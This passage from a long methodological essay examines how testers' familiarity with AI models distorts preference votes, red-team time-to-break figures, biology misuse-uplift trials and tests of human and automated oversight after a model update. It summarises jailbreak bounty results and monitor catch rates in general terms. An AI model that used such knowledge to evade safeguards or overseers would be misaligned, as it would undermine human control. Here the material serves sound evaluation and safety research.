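A leads by 23 points overall but by only 7 among people who use neither model. The two-group calculation from the previous section also gives a lead of 7, with a bonus of 49 points for each model among its own users. A leaderboard could estimate this bonus for many models at once by adding a term for the voter's usual model to the Bradley-Terry calculation, as Arena does for style. The bonus would include everything that makes people vote for their usual model, from recognition to lasting taste, so subtracting it shows which model newcomers would prefer, but not which one will suit them in a year.

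Ignoring ties, a poll needs about 800 votes from different people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% split in a group's preferences, and about 20,000 for a 51% to 49% split. A large leaderboard can easily collect that many for its most popular models, but a company polling fifty employees should look at the reasons they give as well as the totals, because fifty votes are too few to detect such splits reliably.

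Finally, researchers should repeat the vote after people have had time to get used to the models. As in the trial of new employees described earlier, it is best to assign the models at random, with half the raters using A for a month and half using B. If both groups split their votes evenly at the start, and a month later A gets 56% of the votes from the group that used A and 48% from the group that used B, using the models has changed the raters' preferences. The answers they rate should all come from one batch saved at the outset, with half used in each round, so that an update to either model isn't mistaken for a change in preference.

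## Comparing red-teaming and misuse-uplift results

Safety tests also depend on the people who carry them out. Errors can have serious consequences, because a developer may decide to release a model because its red team failed to break it. Red teams usually report either the success rate, which is the share of attacks that get a harmful response, or the time to first success, which is how many hours testers work before they get around the safeguards. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model. The participants are usually novices, since the worry is that AI could let them do dangerous things that once required an expert.

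These figures depend on the tester as well as the model. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but a red teamer chooses each attack based on how the last one went and what has worked on other models. The tester's approach therefore changes with experience, and a result such as "no success in 40 hours" means little unless readers know who did the testing.

### One team, two models

Suppose a red team takes 10 hours to break a model. A year later it tests the next version and again needs 10 hours, so the safeguards don't seem to have improved. But the team has had a year of practice. Let H be the hours that a new team would need, and let s be a team's speed compared with a new team's. Then

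time to first success = H / s

Suppose a red team takes 10 hours to break the older model. If the newer model is twice as hard to break, but practice has made the team twice as fast, the team will again take 10 hours. A new team with the first team's original skill would need 20. The first team's practice therefore makes the newer model look easier to break than it is.

Experience can also make a newer model look harder to break than it is. Suppose the newer model is no harder to break than the older one, but its developer has blocked the attacks that worked before. The team spends 8 hours on variations of those attacks before it tries anything else. If the team works no faster than before, it now needs 18 hours instead of 10, so the newer model looks 80% harder to break, even though a team with no experience of the older model would still need only 10 hours.

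Both effects can occur in the same test. If w is the time wasted on old attacks, the time to first success is H / s + w. If a model is twice as hard and the team testing it is twice as fast but wastes 8 hours, the first success takes 20 / 2 + 8 = 18 hours. That is close to the fresh team's 20 hours only by luck. Nobody could tell from the total alone how large either effect was, and the team can't find out by testing the older model again, because it already knows an attack that works there.

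In the first example, the fresh team's 20 hours and the experienced team's 10 are both useful. Comparing fresh teams shows that the safeguards have become twice as good. But real attackers practise too, and the experienced team's result is a better guide to how long they would need. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards had improved even though the most practised attackers needed no longer than they did a year earlier.

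### Differences between red-team members

Some of the best data on individual red teamers are now mainly of historical interest. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers made on twelve of Anthropic's early models between November 2021 and June 2022. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The researchers also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful answers, and found that some were particularly effective.

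Workers who made more attacks didn't necessarily make better ones. Most earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by sending many near-identical requests. Reviewers and attackers also disagreed about what counted as a success. On a sample of 1,000 attacks, the reviewers' agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two teams could therefore report different success rates partly because their standards differ.

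Ganguli and colleagues sensibly assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. They also reran the analysis with a mixed-effects regression that included a term for each worker's ability, and their main results held. But that term is a single number per person, so it can't account for improvement with practice between a worker's first attack and their 600th.

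The order in which workers attacked the models may also have affected the results. The researchers built the two best-protected kinds of model using attacks on a less protected one, so at least some of those attacks must have come first. Workers who took part in both stages would have had practice by the time they attacked the better-protected models, which would make those models look weaker. But those models had been trained on the kinds of attack that these same workers tended to write, so relying on old attacks would make the models look stronger. Random assignment can't remove either effect unless every model is available from the start.

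The public dataset can't settle this because it doesn't record familiarity. It identifies each worker by an anonymous number, so outsiders can count how many times each worker attacked each model. But it doesn't include the dates of the attacks or the workers' earlier experience with AI.

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that appear nowhere in the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks, which shows that even a large set of attacks can miss types that work. The staff probably knew the models much better than the crowdworkers did, but they were also experts in AI, so familiarity is only one possible reason for their success.

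### What Anthropic recorded in 2025

A later test recorded more about its participants. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested software that screens requests to a model and its answers, and blocks harmful ones. They invited 405 people to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a single approach that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give.

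Applicants said whether they were new to breaking AI models, did it part-time or as a hobby, or hunted for security flaws full-time. Most of those invited had some experience. Their answers measure general skill at red teaming, not familiarity with Claude.

The total number of hours can also be misleading. It averages about 26 hours per active participant, and many participants probably spent their first few hours trying the same things. One person working for 500 hours might find a weakness that twenty people working for 25 hours each would miss. But the test sped up learning in other ways, since participants knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could revise a submission after hearing which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues point out that real attackers would not normally get this feedback.

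The researchers then replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system:

| System | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with screening of requests | 2% |
| The same, with screening of requests and answers | 0.5% |

A model trained only to be helpful should answer almost any forbidden question, so 16% looks surprisingly low. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the screening. Because participants adapted the prompts to the protected system, the unprotected models look safer than they are, so the screening probably helps even more than the table shows.

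The same problem can make a newer system look more secure than it is. Replayed attacks succeeded even less often against an improved version of the screening software, but no participant had tried to break that version, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the result may not be fully representative. Replaying old attacks is a good way to check whether a developer has fixed a known weakness, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to find another.

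Automated red teaming, which OpenAI scaled up in 2026, does not avoid familiarity bias. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers trained against one unchanging model did well mainly against that model and worse against others. A comparison should therefore state which models an automated tester has trained on.

### How unskilled participants hide a risk

Participants who are unskilled at using a model make it look safer in an uplift study too, because they get less out of it than a determined attacker would. Suppose 10% of people can do a dangerous task without AI, and that with the model, 50% of skilled users succeed but only 15% of unskilled users do. If a quarter of the participants are skilled, about 24% of the AI group will succeed. The measured uplift will be 14 percentage points, compared with 40 points for attackers who learn to use the model well.

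The control group doesn't correct for this, since its members never use the model. Comparing successive studies is also risky. If half the participants in a later study are skilled, the uplift rises to about 22 points even though the model is the same. Users' growing skill therefore makes a newer model look more dangerous in an uplift study, as it does in a red-team test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The three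 core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

With four successes in one group and five in the other, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

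Some participants clearly made little use of the models' capabilities. Before the researchers formed the groups, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, including how to give a model images. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong in an experiment. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

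But poor use of the models may not be the main reason for the result. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, nor did those who uploaded more images. This is fairly weak evidence, since people who are stuck may ask for more help. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that many participants lacked manual skills that are easier to learn by watching somebody. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice in biology would struggle to notice such errors however well they wrote prompts.

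The researchers recorded participants' earlier experience with AI and tested whether it changed how much access to the models helped them. They found no significant effect (p = 0.12), but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others. Participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial can't show whether familiarity with one of them helped. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR, says that such trials measure a model's capability combined with participants' ability to use it, and that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real-world effects.

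*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of written and computer-based tasks, gives stronger evidence of poor use. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so on those tasks participants would have done better by handing in the model's answer.

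This suggests that any uplift study with written tasks can easily check its results by running the model alone on the same questions. If the model scores higher than the people who used it, the measured uplift is too low for an attacker who knows when to trust the model. The check doesn't work for laboratory tasks, which a chatbot can't do by itself.

Both studies chose novices by their knowledge of biology, which is a poor guide to their skill with AI. Some of the biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. This may partly explain why that study found a larger benefit, although the difference between answering questions and handling cells is probably more important.

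### Should participants be trained?

As with best elicitation, a developer that wants to know the most harm a model could help somebody do needs participants who can use it well. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, interviewed several people who had run uplift studies. Most thought that participants in tests of maximal capability should receive some training in AI, already be familiar with it, or both. Several also said that results depend significantly on how proficient participants are, which is consistent with what practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about AI literacy.

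The standard provisionally advises reporting participants' training, how much experience they had with AI, which models they used, and whether safeguards were on. That would be an improvement on most published results. But the advice doesn't cover experience with each model separately, although McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may be more familiar with some models than others.

There is also a good case for using untrained participants, because a study's participants should resemble the attackers whose abilities it is meant to predict. Most people who might try to misuse a model have never taken a course in prompting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company staff, who are convenient to recruit, may be more technically sophisticated than many real attackers. A study of AI experts could therefore greatly overstate how many people a model would make dangerous.

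Training only the AI group would distort the result, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that the lessons might also teach some chemistry or biology. Hong and colleagues largely solved both problems by giving both groups the same training, with generic examples that avoided the study's tasks.

Helping people during the study causes similar problems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which five people had ChatGPT and the internet and another five had only the internet. When somebody got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with writing another prompt. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. The help let the researchers observe more of each person's work, but the success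 rates therefore don't describe novices working alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a study's design should follow from an explicit description of the attacker, and this settles much of the disagreement. Untrained participants are a reasonable stand-in for an impulsive attacker but a poor one for someone willing to spend months on a plan, who can also spend a few weeks learning to use a model. The most serious biological threats seem more likely to come from the patient attacker.

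Trained and untrained participants also support different conclusions. If untrained people gain a lot from a model, trained people will probably gain at least as much, so the finding is a clear warning. But trained people might gain a great deal even if untrained people gain nothing. A developer therefore needs skilled participants to show that a model is safe, while a researcher can use anybody to show that it is dangerous. This makes the small difference that Hong and colleagues found only weak reassurance, even about models from 2025, and they say it may be unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case.

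With enough money, a study can include both by randomly giving half of each group extra training. The benefit of skill with AI is then the difference that training makes among users of the model, minus any difference it makes in the control group. But this makes the groups smaller, and 153 people were already too few to detect a moderate effect.

### A procedure for comparing models

The first step is to log each tester's exposure to every model, including earlier versions, as in a trial with ordinary users. The log should separate hours spent attacking a model from everyday use, and list any saved attacks or scripts the tester brings. The organisers can give this saved material to a newcomer to see how much of a team's advantage comes from it.

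The next step is to rotate teams, so that each new model faces one fresh team and one that tested the previous model. The organisers can recruit testers in advance and divide them at random into groups P, Q and R:

| Model | Fresh team | Experienced team |
|---|---|---|
| First | P | None |
| Second | Q | P |
| Third | R | Q |

Comparing fresh teams across the two models shows how the models have changed, and the effect of experience can be measured by having a fresh team and an experienced team test the same model. Suppose team P, while still fresh, breaks the first model in 10 hours. On the second model, P again needs 10 hours, while Q, a fresh team, needs 20. The second model is then twice as hard to break, and experience has doubled P's speed. If P instead needs 28 hours on the second model, it loses more time on its old attacks than its skill saves.

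A group that waits a year will still hear about new attacks from other people. To allow for this, the organisers should give some of the fresh testers the older model at the same time as the others get the newer one. If newcomers can now break the older model in 5 hours instead of 10, the newer model's 20 hours should be compared with 5, which makes it four times as hard for a newcomer to break today. This requires access to the older model with its original safeguards, which developers can arrange more easily than outsiders.

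An uplift study can likewise assign some participants to the previous model. According to the METR article, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, but most of the cost of such trials is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward. Detecting a difference between two models would still take many more participants.

Finally, researchers should report results by hours worked, including the hours of testers who never succeeded. Suppose fresh testers need 10 hours on average to break the older model and 20 to break the newer one, and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. The share who have succeeded then grows like this:

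| Hours worked | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 63% | 39% |
| 20 | 86% | 63% |
| 40 | 98% | 86% |

Reporting only the success rate after 40 hours, 98% for the older model and 86% for the newer one, would make the models look much more alike than they are. Averaging only the times of testers who succeeded would also be misleading. With a 20-hour limit, those averages would be 6.9 hours for the older model and 8.4 for the newer one, so the newer model would seem only about a fifth harder to break when it is twice as hard.

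With few testers, results depend heavily on luck. Under the same assumption, a study needs about 33 independent successes on each model for an 80% chance of detecting that one takes twice as long to break as the other. If a single team takes 10 hours to break one model and 20 to break the next, the difference could easily be chance, even if the team's skill has not changed.

Few organisations have that many skilled red teamers, and some have only one team. Such an organisation can still publish its log and estimate a range for how long a fresh team would have taken. If its team took 10 hours to break the newer model, and practice might have made the team anywhere from no faster to twice as fast, a fresh team would have needed between 10 and 20 hours. This assumes that the experienced team wasted no time on old attacks. The organisation should subtract any wasted hours from the 10 before calculating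 the range, so the log should record when the team was reusing attacks from an earlier model.

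## Testing human oversight when the model changes

Once a model is in use, noticing when it goes wrong is the job of its overseers, such as a lawyer who checks its drafts or a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands. They learn the model's faults partly by watching it fail. When a company replaces the model, some of that knowledge goes out of date, so a test of oversight soon afterward can make the new model look harder to supervise than it will be in a few months.

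### What overseers learn about a model

Suppose the paralegal from the first section checks model A's legal research. After a year she knows that A invents cases mostly in long lists, and that the invented cases have a plausible court and year but often lack a page number. She also distrusts long explanations of why a case is relevant, because A tends to write them when it hasn't found a good case. She has learned A's habits rather than more law, and what she has learned may not apply to model B, which might invent page numbers too and explain everything briefly.

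In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn where an AI fails. They paid people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. In each round, a player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on small circles, and players got feedback after every choice.

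The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. Domain skill and prompting did not help either, so the game isolates the effect of familiarity unusually well.

Players made fewer costly mistakes as the game went on. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, learned to distrust small red circles first and then small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour didn't matter. Players did better when Marvin failed on one kind of object rather than two, and when it always failed on that kind rather than only sometimes. Two equally accurate models can therefore differ in how easy they are to oversee.

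The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones. This may also have excluded slow learners, so people in general may take longer to learn. Language models are probably also harder to learn because their answers vary. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### When a more accurate model gives worse results

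*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to test what happens when the AI changes. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% in the first 75 rounds to 85% in the next 75. For some players, the improved Marvin failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong. If it used to fail on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it failed on objects it used to get right. The first group did better than players whose Marvin never changed, but the second group did worse, even though its AI had become more accurate.

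The payoffs show how this can happen. With Marvin at 80%, a player who knows exactly when it fails will accept 80 answers in every 100 and earn 320 cents. Suppose Marvin improves to 85%, and k of its 15 remaining errors are on objects that the player has learned to trust. Until she notices, she will accept the same 80 answers as before and earn

4(80 − k) − 16k = 320 − 20k

| New errors on trusted objects (k) | Cents per 100 rounds before she adapts | Cents per 100 rounds once she has adapted |
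|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 340 |
| 5 | 220 | 340 |
| 15 | 20 | 340 |

The better AI eventually earns her an extra 20 cents per 100 rounds, but in the worst case it costs her 300 cents per 100 rounds until she adapts. If she takes 100 rounds to notice the change, she will need another 1,500 to make up the loss.

Players in the experiment did relearn, and their scores steadied, but 75 rounds may have been too few to show the long-run benefit. The new errors also followed a rule with three features instead of two, so part of the loss may have come from the pattern being harder, not just unfamiliar. Real overseers can also use their domain skill. A doctor may see that a prediction makes no sense for an elderly patient, even if the old model never made that mistake. An experienced professional would therefore probably lose less than the players did.

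Bansal and colleagues propose a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

The compatibility score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors. The paper says it is 0 if all the errors are new, but the formula usually can't go that low. In the worst case in the table, both versions are right on 65 of the 80 objects that the old one got right, so the score is 81%. That is high even though all of the new model's errors are on objects the player trusts. A clearer measure is the share of the new model's errors that are on cases the old model got right, which is 100% here.

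Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. The researchers trained two kinds of simple classifier to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved performance in all six combinations, but the new classifiers got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old ones had got right. Most updates change a model less drastically, so they may preserve more of its correct predictions.

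A developer can improve compatibility by adding a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ puts more weight on staying correct where the old model was correct. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by tailoring the update to each user. In one test, the best version for each kind of user improved the trade-off by 4% to about 60%.

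Tailoring makes sense because people miss a new error only where they have stopped checking. An update that is harmless for an overseer who reads everything can harm one who has learned to skip the parts that A always got right. The risk is especially high for someone who moves from A to a rival company's model, since the rival had no reason to preserve A's successes.

### How experience can reduce checking

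Knowing which errors a model tends to make helps only if people still look for them, and people may stop looking after the model has worked well for a long time. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated systems "automation bias".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's oversight of the coding agent Claude Code changes as they gain experience with it. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

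Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product. To judge the change, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users missed at each level of experience.

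In the same study, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users did not return to close supervision each time a new model came out. However, people switch to new versions at different times, which could hide a brief return to caution. If trust does carry over, users are relying on the old version's record before anyone has checked the new version's work.

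Users may also come to rely on the agent's questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Someone used to this may assume there is no problem when an agent asks nothing. If a replacement asks fewer questions, that person could check its work too little on complex tasks, where it is most likely to be wrong.

According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who reads every request could still approve 93% if 95% were harmless.

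Experiments can reveal more because researchers know which advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

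A little experience with AI may therefore make people rely on it more, and a lot may make them rely on it less. But the advice was right or wrong at random, and these percentages include changes for the better. Background also meant general exposure to AI, such as reading about it, programming or using applications that contain it. Nobody had used the AI in the experiment before, so the results are not direct evidence about familiarity with a particular model.

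Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, and the two surveys were three years apart.

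The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, 14% of the time compared with 23%, so they may have followed less bad advice because they were more stubborn, not because they were better at recognising errors. To find out, we need to know how often each group rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45% of rounds, but that figure seems to include rounds where participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, not only those where the AI disagreed with the participant.

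### Separating detection from willingness to flag

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to report them. It assumes that each output makes an overseer more or less suspicious, that wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average than right ones, and that the overseer flags an output when suspicion passes some threshold. Hits are the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and false alarms are the share of right outputs flagged. The ability to tell the two apart is

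d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. An overseer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d' of 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1. Her threshold is −z(false alarms) ≈ 1.3, which is how many standard deviations more suspicious than the average correct output something must seem before she flags it.

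Now suppose her company replaces the model and her hits fall to 60%. This could happen in two ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| New model, lost detection | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| New model, greater leniency | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 2.1 |

If her false alarm rate stays at 10%, she has lost some of her ability to detect errors, because the new model's mistakes look more like good work to her. She could catch 80% of errors again by being stricter, but she would then flag 24% of the correct outputs. She needs practice on the new model's errors, with feedback on which ones she missed.

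If her false alarms have fallen to 2%, she can tell right outputs from wrong ones slightly better than before but flags only those she is nearly sure are wrong. If she lowered her threshold enough to catch 80% of errors, she would flag only 7% of right outputs. More practice at spotting errors would not address her leniency. Her employer should find out the reason for it, since she may be overworked, tired of colleagues complaining about false alarms, or impressed by the new model's reputation.

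Leniency doesn't always need correcting, because a more accurate model gives an overseer less to flag. Suppose the old model gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong. If the overseer misses 20% of the old model's errors and 40% of the new one's, she misses 20 errors with each. She raises 90 false alarms with the old model. With the new one, she raises 95 if she has lost detection but only 19 if she has become lenient. A company might be happy with the lenient result, which saves a lot of checking and lets through no more errors than before. If she has lost detection, the company gains almost nothing from the new model's lower error rate, because just as many errors get through and false alarms don't fall.

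### Whether feedback helps

There is some evidence that feedback helps people work with AI. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback during the main task.

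The researchers measured how far people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 |

The pattern for explanations makes sense because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing when people get no feedback. Feedback can teach them which explanations to distrust, as it did for the paralegal. In studies with explanations, the estimated benefit of feedback is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94).

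But the estimate of 0.30 comes from just 24 results in four studies, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that randomized experiments are needed before anyone can conclude that feedback causes the improvement. Every player in the game with Marvin received feedback, so the game shows that people can learn an AI's errors with feedback but not how much worse they would do without it.

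Comparing two models without giving overseers feedback is still informative, but only about overseers who never find out what they missed. That is realistic in some jobs. A doctor, for example, may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, whereas a programmer learns within minutes that code doesn't run.

### How to compare two models

To compare how well people can oversee A and B, researchers should first run both models on the same tasks and have independent experts mark each output right or wrong. Overseers then check a mixture of right and wrong outputs without knowing which are which. The errors should be ones the models made, because invented errors would not follow the patterns that overseers learn. A few identical artificial errors, such as a wrong date, are worth adding to both sets to check that people pay equal attention to both models. Researchers should also hide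 the models' names, as in a preference vote.

If half the outputs in the test are wrong, overseers will probably be more alert than they would be at work. With that proportion, about 215 wrong outputs and 215 right ones per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d' from 2.1 to 1.5. With one error in ten, which is closer to ordinary work, the same chance requires about 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones per model. Both tests would need more outputs than this in practice, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

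The overseers should include people used to A, people used to B and people new to both. Everyone checks some work from each model at the start. The researchers then randomly assign half of each group to practise with A and half with B, with feedback after every judgement, and retest them on new outputs from that model. The values of d' might look like this:

| Overseers | A, first contact | B, first contact | A, after practice | B, after practice |
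|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to A | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Used to B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| New to both | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A company that tested only its users of A, before they had practiced with B, would conclude that A is much easier to oversee. The two models are equally easy for newcomers at first, and B is slightly easier for every group after practice. A company that switches to B should therefore expect weaker oversight at first, and could have people check each other's work until they have enough practice. The researchers should report hits and false alarms as well as d', since users of A may also be more lenient with one model than with the other.

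Domain skill also needs a separate measure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Part of this gap comes from the method, since one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than being corrected by it. Even so, if A's overseers are experts and B's are novices, a difference in d' may have little to do with either model. A short test in which overseers check human-written work would help separate domain skill from familiarity.

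Researchers should repeat the test after every update, though it need not always be large. They can first run the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks with known answers, repeating each task several times because outputs vary, and count the new version's errors on tasks that the old version reliably got right. If there are many, overseers need a full retest and probably some practice; otherwise, a small test is enough. Some human testing is still necessary because the new version may fail on the same tasks as before but explain its wrong answers more persuasively.

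People may also be more vigilant in a test than at work. An employer can check this by occasionally adding known errors to ordinary work, provided staff have agreed in advance and somebody removes any errors they miss before the work is used. Comparing the results with those of the formal test shows whether people miss errors because they can't recognise them or because they have stopped looking.

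### Whether automated monitors make familiarity unimportant

People increasingly leave checking to software. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes how OpenAI's Codex can pass final approval to a separate reviewer agent and programmers rely more on evidence such as automated tests. A software monitor doesn't get tired, and developers can test it on thousands of outputs before each update. If it catches most errors, the human overseer's familiarity with the model may hardly matter.

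Suppose a model produces 1,000 wrong outputs, and an overseer catches 80% of them if she is familiar with the model but 60% if it is new to her. Working alone, she would miss 200 errors from the familiar model or 400 from the new one. If a monitor catches 90% of the errors first, only 100 reach her, and she misses 20 or 40. The monitor reduces the number of extra errors she misses because of unfamiliarity from 200 to 20.

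For much everyday work, that makes the problem small enough to ignore, especially if mistakes are easy to undo. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible. But unfamiliarity doubles the number of missed errors, which matters if a single one could be disastrous. The calculation assumes that errors the monitor misses are no harder for a person to spot than the rest. They may well be harder, since the monitor will already have removed the obvious ones. The overseer may also check less carefully because she trusts the monitor.

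Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, and says the aim should be for people to be able to monitor effectively and intervene when it matters. That seems right, but being able to stop a new model is not enough if the overseer doesn't recognise its mistakes.

A monitor can also be out of date. If its developers tuned it on the old model's errors, it may catch fewer of the new model's, just as automated attackers trained against one model did worse against others. Suppose each model makes 1,000 errors, and the monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to 80% when the model changes. Then 200 errors reach the overseer instead of 100. If her own catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, she misses 80 errors instead of 20. The monitor therefore needs to be retested on the same outputs as the people, so that the developer can see which errors get past both.
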